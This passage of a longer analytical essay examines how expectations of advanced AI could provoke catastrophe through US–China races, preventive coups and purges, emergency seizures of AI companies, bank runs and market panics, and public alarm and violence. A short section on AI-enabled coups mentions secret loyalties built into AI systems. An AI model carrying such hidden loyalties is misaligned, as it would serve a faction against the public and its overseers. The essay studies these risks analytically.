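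Staying out of a race can also be a worse mistake than running one needlessly. The race against Hitler turned out to be unnecessary, but if the physicists had stayed out and been wrong, the Nazis might have had the only atomic bombs. If losing a race is 50 times as bad as running one needlessly, it makes sense to run whenever the chance that the rival is serious exceeds 2%. On this view, the history of false alarms is a weak argument for complacency.

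Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a lead can make AI safer, because a country far ahead of its rival can slow down at the most dangerous moment and put more work into alignment, while a country level with its rival can't. The leading country could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has similarly called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team takes more care as its lead grows, which partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument.

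These arguments are strong against simply stopping and hoping that China will follow, but weaker as reasons to race to superintelligence. The comparison with insurance works only if the precaution is bearable. In 1942 it mostly required money and labour, whereas a race to superintelligence might itself cause a war or a loss of control. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the Manhattan Project, recognised that a precaution could be too dangerous when colleagues wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run a real risk of ending humanity.

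Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States could use a lead in the way Aschenbrenner hopes. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little interest in that from the Trump administration. China's best open-weight models are only about three months behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a rival that close takes very few precautions. Racing harder would make AI safer only if it widened the gap and the United States then slowed down. The Pentagon, which wants each new model in use within 30 days, has shown little sign of planning to slow down.

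## Seizing power before AI changes who holds it

Advanced AI could change who holds power within countries as well as between them. An army, a security service or a group of wealthy backers might come to believe that a ruler will soon be able to do without them, and try to take power while the ruler still needs them. A ruler who expects this might arrest their leaders first. No known coup or purge has had this motive. The case for taking the risk seriously is based on theory and on an analogy with soldiers who feared that other soldiers would replace them.

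### Why soldiers might not wait

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, describes two ways in which a government's dependence on its security forces restrains it. The forces can refuse orders. They can also overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, if it treats them or the part of the population they come from badly enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI able to do much of the work of soldiers, police and spies would weaken both restraints.

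Officers who expect machines to replace them stand to lose both their jobs and the power that protects those jobs. The ruler could promise them generous pay for life but would have little reason to keep the promise once machines guarded the palace. This is a commitment problem like the one between states.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, modelled the same problem between a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can threaten a revolution only at certain times, such as in a recession, when they have less to lose. They can't rely on a promise of future income, because the elite could break it once the threat passes. The elite may therefore have to give them the vote, which is harder to take back. Later in the model, the elite may get a chance to mount a coup. The poor may promise low taxes to prevent it, but the elite may not believe them and may retake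 power, even though a coup wastes wealth that both sides could have shared.

In this model, a group with temporary power has reason to use it to get something lasting. The reason is stronger if the group expects AI to end its power for good, because it would not expect another chance.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) applies similar reasoning to soldiers. A new democratic government inherits a large army from the old regime and wants to reform it. The soldiers know this, so they disregard promises of future pay, and what the government gives them now may be less than they could take by ruling the country themselves.

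In this model, democracy is more secure when the country needs its army for defence, because soldiers can then believe the government's promise to keep the army strong. AI that could defend the borders would remove this protection. Until such AI arrived, an arms race might make a coup less likely, since a government that fears war needs its soldiers. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that natural resources make coups against democracies more likely, because soldiers who take power get the income. A very profitable AI industry might be just as tempting, although its engineers, unlike an oil field, could leave the country.

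A hypothetical example shows how much a ruler might have to pay. Suppose an officer corps receives 10 a year and normally expects to do so for 20 more years, for a total of 200. A coup has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the officers secure the same 200, and if it fails, they lose 60. The coup is therefore worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 60 = 70. This is less than 200, so officers who expect to keep their posts have no reason to attempt it.

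Now suppose that AI will replace the officers in five years, and that from next year the ruler will have enough armed drones to defeat any coup. Waiting is worth only 50, so the officers attempt a coup now. They would not believe a promise of later raises, so to stop them the ruler has to pay them an extra 20 this year, which triples their pay. If AI will replace them in one year, waiting is worth only 10, and the ruler has to pay them seven times the usual amount.

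The example assumes that a successful coup would save the officers' posts, but it might not. The generals who took over would have the same reason to automate the army as the ruler they had removed. A captain who expected the generals to replace him in five years anyway would value the coup at 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 60 = −5, so he would not join it. The argument is therefore stronger for the few people who would control the machines than for the many whose help they would need.

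### How this differs from a coup carried out with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a different danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, somebody might build secret loyalties into AI that the government relies on, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. These coups can't happen until the AI exists, whereas a preventive coup is motivated by AI's expected arrival and carried out with ordinary soldiers and tanks, so it does as much damage if the AI never works.

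A general who expects the president to carry out an AI-enabled coup has a strong reason to stage an ordinary one first. Warnings about AI-enabled coups could therefore encourage preventive coups.

### Ghana in 1966

Ghana's army overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah on 24 February 1966. Baynham (1985), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, traces the coup largely to the officers' fear that Nkrumah was building forces to replace them. Nkrumah had dismissed the army's British officers in September 1961 and did not fully trust the Ghanaians who replaced them, especially after attempts on his life in 1962 and 1964. He created a National Security Service that answered directly to him. It included new intelligence units and a presidential guard with Soviet training and equipment.

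The guard began in 1960 as a largely ceremonial unit. By February 1966 it had about 50 officers and 1,200 men, with armoured cars and field artillery, while many regular soldiers lacked equipment and clothing. It was still much smaller than the regular army, which had 5,700 men at independence in 1957 and had expanded since. But army officers had heard of outline plans to enlarge the guard to three to five battalions. In July 1965 Nkrumah formally removed it from army command and sacked the chief of defence staff, Stephen Otu, and his deputy, Joseph Ankrah.

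Baynham has "little doubt" that the army would have withered away if Nkrumah had completed his plans. The officers attacked the new units first. They acted on what they expected to happen, since the guard could not yet have done the army's job.

They also had other motives. An April 1966 article in Africa Report described officers who valued military professionalism and believed that the country's politics and economy were deteriorating fast under Nkrumah. Ankrah, whom Nkrumah had sacked, became head of the new government. Some of Baynham's evidence comes from officers who took part in the coup and had reason to present it as self-defence.

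### What happens when rulers create rival forces

Nkrumah's method, which political scientists call counterbalancing, is to set up guards, militias or secret police outside the military's command to protect against a coup. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data from many countries and sixteen case studies to test whether this works. It found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect a new regime to disband them.

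But counterbalancing also seems to provoke coup attempts. For a later book, De Bruin compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that counterbalancing can make the regular army resentful.

This is the best statistical evidence for the argument about AI, but it has two important weaknesses. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Emily VanMeter notes that De Bruin can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already face a high risk of a coup. The result also depends on the type of force. New militias and intelligence services increase the risk, but De Bruin found no statistically significant relationship for presidential guards or militarised police. Ghana only partly fits this pattern, because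 Nkrumah created new intelligence services but the officers resented the guard most.

An AI surveillance system might loosely resemble a new intelligence service, and armed drones around a palace might loosely resemble a guard. But a human guard can join a coup or refuse to fire, while working drones would do neither unless the plotters gained control of them. Plotters would therefore have more reason to act before the drones arrived than Ghana's officers had to act before the guard grew.

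Most coups kill too few people to count as large-scale catastrophes. The greater danger is fighting between opposing forces. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when there is an armed counterweight to the military. She compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war. In a country with nuclear weapons, the opposing sides might also fight for control of those weapons.

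### Whether the ruler would strike first

Authoritarian rulers often purge their militaries. The dataset introduced in *Purging Militaries* records 1,007 purges under 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. A ruler who fears a preventive coup would probably purge the likely plotters before they can act.

The evidence mostly suggests that dictators purge rivals when those rivals are weak, rather than when they are most threatening. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that purging officers who are still strong could set off the coup the ruler fears, so dictators are more likely to remove rivals who are temporarily less able to stage one. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Sudduth, then writing as Koga, tested a related idea on purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to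 2003. The results supported the view that a recent coup, successful or failed, gives a dictator an opportunity to purge because the elite finds it harder to organise another. President Erdoğan's purge of the Turkish army and public service after the failed coup of 2016 fits this pattern.

Two Ottoman sultans show what can happen when a ruler tries to replace a powerful army. Selim III created a new force on European lines, and in 1807 soldiers opposed to it overthrew him with support from the Janissaries, the old infantry corps. Mahmud II, who took the throne in 1808, spent years winning over officers and strengthening his artillery before he announced a new force in 1826. The Janissaries mutinied, his gunners shelled their barracks, and thousands of them died.

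A ruler who expected AI to make the army unnecessary would do well to copy Mahmud by reassuring the officers until the AI was ready and then purging them. A purge that relied on that AI would not be a catastrophe caused by the expectation of AI, because it could not happen without the AI itself. If Sudduth is right, the officers' fears are more dangerous than the ruler's before AI arrives. The officers can follow this reasoning too, so a friendly ruler might worry them as much as a hostile one.

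Some rulers would still purge too early, and other research on autocracies has found that purging insiders increases the risk of a coup. The method may matter too. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* reports that rulers in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020 most often purged elites by imprisoning them, which is less likely than killing them to provoke violence from others in the regime.

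### Reasons to doubt that it would happen

Plotters need to act together, and they can't choose a moment from a vague expectation about AI. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting study, cites Belkin and Schofer's distinction between the conditions that make a country prone to coups and the events that trigger one. Fear of AI might make a country more prone to coups without triggering one. The officers who overthrew Nkrumah in Ghana moved while he was away in Beijing, soon after coups elsewhere in West Africa. If a government automated a few guard posts one year and some intelligence work the next, there might never be a moment when each plotter was confident that the others would move. A government could create such a moment by mistake, for example by announcing the date on which machines would take over the defence of the capital.

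It is also unclear who would lose from AI. It might make infantry officers unnecessary while making officers who command drones or run cyber operations more valuable, which would give those officers a reason to defend the ruler. Earlier changes in military technology mostly passed without a coup. When tanks replaced horses, many British and American cavalry officers objected but then learned to command tanks.

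Uncertainty could make members of a ruler's inner circle more loyal or less. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) compares two models. In one, members are unsure only of what would happen to them after a coup, which gives them a reason to stay loyal. In the other, they are equally unsure of their future under the present ruler. Expectations about AI would make insiders less sure of their future under the present ruler, which would weaken that reason for loyalty. But these expectations would not give them grounds to think a new ruler would treat them any better.

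The countries most prone to coups are not the ones building the most advanced AI. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that military influence in government was the strongest predictor in one statistical project, more than six times as important as the next variable. Predicted risk was about 10 percentage points higher where there had been a coup in the previous five years. Neither the United States nor China has had a recent coup, and civilians control the army in both. De Bruin cautions that her book is about countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and that it does not cover self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power. A preventive military coup therefore seems most plausible in a country that buys AI-run security systems from abroad. It could be disastrous for that country without endangering the rest of the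 world.

### Emergency takeovers of AI companies

In the United States, an attempt to seize power in anticipation of advanced AI would more likely begin with an emergency order than a military coup. Suppose a president hears that some executives and generals plan to use a company's next model to take control of the government. The president declares an emergency, sends troops into the leading AI companies and puts a few loyal officials in charge of their computers. When the opposition objects, he arrests its leaders and postpones the election.

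Even if the next model fails, the arrests and the lost election have still happened. These harms pass the counterfactual test if the president was acting on the forecast. If he was using it as an excuse, he might have found another, but the forecast would still matter if soldiers and judges obeyed him because they believed it. If he then uses the companies' existing models to read private messages and identify his opponents, that harm comes from AI in use, and the takeover also becomes an AI-enabled coup.

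Americans are already openly debating government control of AI companies, which would not in itself be a coup. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer argues against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. The government has also been buying into private companies by ordinary means. Klaassen writes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) that it owns stakes in 40 of them, and describes these stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy.

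A public policy differs from a seizure of power mostly in who can reverse it. If Congress nationalises a company by law, a later Congress can sell it, and a new president takes over its management after an election. An emergency order that puts the company under a president's personal allies guarantees neither. Opponents who expected such an order might try to act first, perhaps by moving the most capable models abroad or by asking sympathetic officers to guard them, and the president would see this as proof of a plot.

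Courts can stop a takeover if the government obeys them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back. A president who expected AI to settle who would govern the country from then on would lose much more by obeying such a ruling, and might refuse.

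## Panics in markets and among the public

Investors and ordinary people can also cause a disaster, without anyone planning it, by acting on what they expect of AI. In a panic, each person sells assets, withdraws money or flees to protect themselves, and the damage comes from many people doing so at once.

### How a bank run works

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains how depositors can ruin a sound bank. Banks let people withdraw their money at any time but put most of it into loans and projects that take years to pay off. A bank that has to sell those assets early gets less for them.

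Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank whose assets will be worth $120 next year but would sell for only $80 today. If ten people need their money now, the bank sells an eighth of its assets to pay them. The rest will be worth $105 next year, or about $1.17 for each of the other 90 people. But if all 100 people rush to withdraw, the bank sells everything, pays the first 80 in the queue and has nothing left for the last 20.

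| People who withdraw today | What each person who waits gets next year |
|---|---|
| 10 | $1.17 |
| 30 | $1.07 |
| 40 | $1.00 |
| 60 | $0.75 |
| 80 or more | Nothing |

A depositor should wait if they expect fewer than 40 withdrawals and join the queue if they expect more. If all depositors share either expectation, it will come true, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases. Diamond and Dybvig write that the shift in expectations behind a run "could depend on almost anything".

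They contrast their model with an older explanation, in which depositors run to cut their losses after the bank's assets have lost value. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, since bad news about a bank's assets also makes depositors wonder what other depositors will do.

A bank run damages the wider economy because the bank calls in its loans, which forces its borrowers to abandon productive work. Diamond and Dybvig concluded that bank runs directly caused much of the economic harm of the Great Depression.

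A bank can stop a run by limiting withdrawals. If the bank in the example promised to stop paying out after ten withdrawals, the other 90 people would have no reason to queue. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people need their money. Government deposit insurance can work even when the bank doesn't know. If the government guarantees everyone at least a dollar, depositors lose nothing by waiting, whatever the others do.

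### Which expectations about AI could cause a run

If investors decide that AI will take over translation within five years, shares in a translation company might lose half their value. This would be an ordinary revaluation, even if it happened in an afternoon, because the selling does not reduce the company's profits. Anyone who keeps the shares still owns the same part of those profits, and does well if the sellers are wrong about AI.

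An AI company that depends on its lenders' confidence could face a run. For example, a company might have $100 million of loans due for renewal and a half-built data centre that is worth $50 million now but will be worth $150 million when finished. If every lender renewed, they would all be repaid. But a lender who expects the others to refuse will want its money back before they get theirs, and the company may fail even though customers are waiting for the data centre to open.

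AI could also give depositors a reason to run on ordinary banks. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical way to crack mathematical problems used in encryption, though nobody could yet use it for practical attacks. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell by more than 4% and then recovered. If depositors believed that a later model could soon empty their accounts, they might withdraw their money. Banks could then fail even if no model ever broke into an account. Deposit insurance would reassure some people, but it has limits, and others might doubt that it covered theft by AI.

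Fear of unemployment can be partly self-fulfilling too. A family that expects AI to take its jobs has good reason to spend less. If millions of families do this, shops and restaurants lose customers and lay off staff whom AI could not have replaced. This happens more slowly than a bank run, so governments have more time to respond by cutting taxes or interest rates.

### What the expectation should do to interest rates

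Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting it should raise long-term interest rates, whether people are hopeful or afraid. People who expect to be much richer have less need to save, and people who expect to die have no use for savings. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract money. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

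r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, g is the expected growth of consumption, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and m is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate is 11%. If expected growth stays at 2% but people see a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the rate is 5%.

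*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used similar reasoning to argue that investors did not expect AGI soon, because interest rates would otherwise have been high. Rates are higher now, with the ten-year US Treasury yield at 5.05% on 1 December, but this is weak evidence that investors have started to expect AGI. The yield includes compensation for inflation, and The Korea Times attributed that day's rise to higher oil prices and strong economic news.

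*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason to compete for wealth before the AI arrives. In its model, AI takes over work, and each household's share of the AI's labour depends on how rich it is at the time. Households accept lower returns from productive capital because being rich then is so valuable. If shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Much of the effort to get richer is wasted, since nobody's share changes if every household doubles its wealth.

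A sudden rise in interest rates could do serious harm by itself, because it lowers the value of existing bonds. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 at an interest rate of 3% but only $23 at 5%. Silicon Valley Bank held many long-term bonds when rates rose in 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI. On 9 March 2023 its depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. A sudden widespread belief in transformative AI could cause similar losses at many banks at once. However, the models show only that such a belief should raise rates, and most investors have never behaved as though they believed transformative AI was coming.

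### What has happened in markets so far

The first large AI sell-off followed DeepSeek's release of its cheap R1 model in January 2025, which made investors wonder whether AI companies would need so many expensive chips. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Its shares rose about 9% the next day and passed their earlier record by the middle of the year.

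In February 2026, investors worried that AI's success would damage the economy. Matt Shumer, an AI executive, published an essay arguing that white-collar workers should be afraid, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had 85 million views. On 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research released a scenario called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It centers on a feedback loop in which the owners of computing power collect the gains from AI while mass unemployment ruins the consumer economy (Turakhiya, 2026). In the scenario, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls to 3,500.

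The next day the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points, or less than 2%. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the scenario the main cause, though Citrini had said it was not a prediction. Another column at TheStreet Pro noted that the financial press had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised it as accusing Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

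Citrini's scenario contained no new facts about AI, so any effect it had came from changing what investors expected, perhaps including what they expected each other to do. But nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the scenario and how much to the tariffs.

The falls that autumn were larger and had almost the opposite cause. After the S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October, investors began to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 2.58% on 22 October, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026). On 30 October it fell by more than 3.5%, and Intel's shares dropped by as much as 30%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026).

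The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, shortly after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the narrower Nasdaq-100 lost about $2.3 trillion in value. Six days later, the S&P 500 was back within 2.6% of its record, according to The Daily News' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026).

The S&P 500 then fell more steeply, losing 8.6% in the week to 20 November, and South Korea prepared to use its market stabilisation fund, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). That left the index more than 10% below its record. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, cited bubble fears, the election results and a scandal that had removed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Japan's and South Korea's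 main indexes each fell by more than 5% overnight.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on the next trading day, 23 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 31%, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value, and that the S&P 500 rose 4.73%. Nvidia's chips had not improved since Friday, so the rise shows how much the share price depended on confidence in the company's future. By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record. It fell another 1.5% on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), but was still 5.5% above its close on 20 November.

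Losses caused by doubts about AI can also count as harm from expecting it. If investors had expected less, share prices would not have been so high and could not have fallen as far. Such a bust is most likely if advanced AI never arrives.

None of these sell-offs was close to a catastrophe. On 20 November most American shares outside technology rose, and Troise and Veiga reported that consumer sentiment had improved sharply that month. Yields on ten-year US government debt fell on both 5 and 20 November, whereas under Chow and colleagues' theory they should rise if investors suddenly start to expect transformative AI. Investors may have been losing faith in AI, or buying government bonds because they considered them safer than shares.

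### How a sell-off could become a financial crisis

The size of a fall in share prices is a poor guide to the harm it will do. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was mild. Losses on American mortgages in 2007 and 2008 were initially much smaller, yet they set off a worldwide recession because banks and other lenders had borrowed heavily to hold those loans.

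Debt passes losses on AI investments to people who did not choose to bet on AI. Suppose shareholders put $20 million into a data centre and a bank lends the other $80 million. If the building loses 30% of its value and the company defaults, the shareholders lose everything and the bank loses $10 million. A bank with only $8 million of its own money to absorb the loss can no longer repay all its depositors, who then have reason to rush to withdraw their money. If shareholders had paid for the whole data centre, they would have lost $30 million and the bank would have lost nothing.

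Official bodies became more worried during 2025 that an AI bust could harm the wider financial system. In October, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies had not relied on debt to pay for the boom. Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of that money to come from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt, and warned that lenders' losses could then make a fall in AI share prices more dangerous. By November 2026, doubts about debt-funded construction had been among investors' first concerns, according to *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* (Rennison, 2026).

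Central banks can lend to sound banks during a run, which works much like deposit insurance. They have less experience rescuing the private funds and bond investors that finance many data centres. Cutting interest rates to help borrowers might also make inflation worse if a crisis began in conditions like those of early December 2026, when many investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise rates because of inflation.

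The Bank of England's warning is plausible, but a financial crisis would occur only if the debt were large compared with lenders' own money, many loans came due while markets were falling, and governments responded too slowly. Public share prices provide little information about any of these conditions.

### The public alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and, in a public post, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported the next day that the post had 104 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then said publicly that he thought there was a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

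Polls in September 2026 showed widespread fear of AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. A few days later, on 22 September, Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

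Much of this fear predated Coxon's resignation. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The polls asked different questions, so the difference between 53% and 73% does not measure the effect of the resignation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

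People mostly responded in ordinary ways. They talked about the warning and kept using chatbots, which 85% of users in the 2025 survey had found at least somewhat helpful. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. AI executives also called for a slowdown, and politicians in several countries proposed new rules. In November, American voters elected some candidates who wanted fewer data centres.

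Investors were even calmer. When the executives' warning of human extinction and calls for a slowdown reached the markets on 14 September, the Nasdaq fell just 0.6%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Doubts about AI profits two months later were followed by a much larger fall. Investors who think data centres will lose money have a clear reason to prefer cash to Nvidia shares, while the fear that everyone may die gives them no obvious reason to do so.

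### Violence by people who fear AI

A few people have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously involved with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence and had cut ties with him. In April 2026, police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man was carrying writings about AI's danger to humanity.

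If one in a million of the Americans who fear extinction became violent, that would be more than a hundred people. The real number seems to be far smaller, and survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do. But a few people are enough to cause violence, so it remains possible even if most people stay calm.

### Why mass panic is rare

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that frightened people do not lose control and trample each other, although officials and film-makers often assume they will. Enrico Quarantelli, who interviewed survivors from the 1950s onwards and helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio, concluded that panic flight was uncommon. It tended to occur when people believed that their way out was closing and that nobody would help them. In the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, about 99% of the people below the floors that were hit got out,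 and many of them helped strangers down the stairs.

Quarantelli's conditions for panic resemble those of a bank run, in which each person who gets out makes it harder for the rest to follow. This suggests that fear of AI might cause a rush when people think they can gain by acting before their neighbours. People who fear superintelligence have little to gain this way, because they have nowhere to escape to. They have more to gain if they think cash, fuel or food will run out, as shoppers did when they emptied supermarket shelves in March 2020. A rumour that AI was about to shut down payment systems would therefore be more likely to cause a rush than a credible forecast of extinction in ten years.

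People may also react strongly to a danger they can't see. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. His advice applied to about 3,500 people, but some 144,000 left the wider area. Leaving was a reasonable precaution because the authorities had given conflicting accounts of the danger. Most of those who left drove to stay with relatives or friends.

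Officials who fear a public panic can do more harm than the public does. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess called this "elite panic" in a 2008 article. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials and journalists repeated rumours of mass murder and looting that were largely false. Because the authorities feared a breakdown of order, the mayor told about 1,500 police officers to control looters instead of searching for survivors, and people who needed rescue waited longer.

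A government that feared panic over AI might hide its own scientists' warning. If the warning leaked, people would have good reason to distrust later reassurances, including true ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a more open approach in September, telling CBS News that AI development needed to slow down but people did not need to panic. The public's mild response supports this approach, though his warning was about a danger years away. Nobody knows how people would respond if several governments announced that they expected superintelligence within weeks.

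### Which panics could become catastrophic

A financial crisis is the most likely of these panics to cause catastrophic harm. During the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and thousands of banks failed. Governments now have deposit insurance and much more experience of lending in a crisis, so a repeat is unlikely. The risk will grow if companies continue to borrow for data centres that will be profitable only if AI improves very quickly. A crash would also make it harder to raise money for AI research, so investors' fear of AI's economic effects could delay its development.

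Riots or mass flight seem much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Fear of extinction is already common, and people have mostly expressed it in surveys, arguments and votes. A sudden shortage of money or essential goods could still set off riots or flight, but governments can usually restore supplies before people starve.

Violence by individuals would be most dangerous during an international crisis. If someone who fears superintelligence set fire to an American data centre while the United States and China were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, American officials might suspect China before the police had identified the arsonist. Even a confession might not persuade them that the arsonist acted alone, because a foreign intelligence service could have recruited someone with those beliefs.

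## Ways to make the expectation less dangerous

Most proposals for preventing an attack try to change one of three beliefs: that an attack would work, that the winner of the race will crush the loser, and that the rival is secretly ahead. A leader who gives up any one of these beliefs has no reason to order an attack.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups a government's options into three approaches. It can protect its AI industry so well that an attack looks futile, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive by reassuring and rewarding its rival. He expects any real strategy to combine them, but one approach can undermine another. For example, a government that hides its data centres to protect them makes it harder for a rival to check what is inside.

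### Making an attack look futile

Mueller calls his first approach "protect and preempt". Protection includes air defences, concealment, hardened buildings, tighter security for software and staff, and spare capacity. Suppose a training run needs seven data centres and an attacker could destroy three. A company that builds ten can continue the run after the attack, though ten cost about 43% more than seven. A single cyberattack might still stop all ten if they run the same software.

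A government builds these defences in advance, so its rival doesn't have to believe any promise or threat, only that an attack would probably fail. But the government also has to pay for them in advance, and the rival can attack whatever weak point remains. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if attempts have some downside. A hacker with a 1% chance of getting in has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so attacks with little downside will continue.

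"Preempt" means weakening the rival's ability to attack before the rival can use it, for example by disabling its hacking units. Mueller warns that this could start a major war between the United States and China, which is what preempting is meant to prevent.

Threats of punishment already do much to deter a large missile attack, because both countries have nuclear weapons. They work less well against a small attack that the attacker can deny carrying out. A threat to respond in kind is also weak, because a country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's. The victim would have to threaten something more valuable, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would carry out such a threat over a ruined training run. Mueller thinks the ability to identify an attacker is useful under any strategy.

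Frelinger and Mueller developed the case for protection into a strategy they call AGI Rideout, which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, which could change quickly. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

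Rideout addresses both sides' fears. A resilient AI industry gives China less hope of stopping the American project by force. Better defences against AI-enabled weapons give the United States less reason to attack a Chinese project, because losing the race would no longer mean losing everything. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

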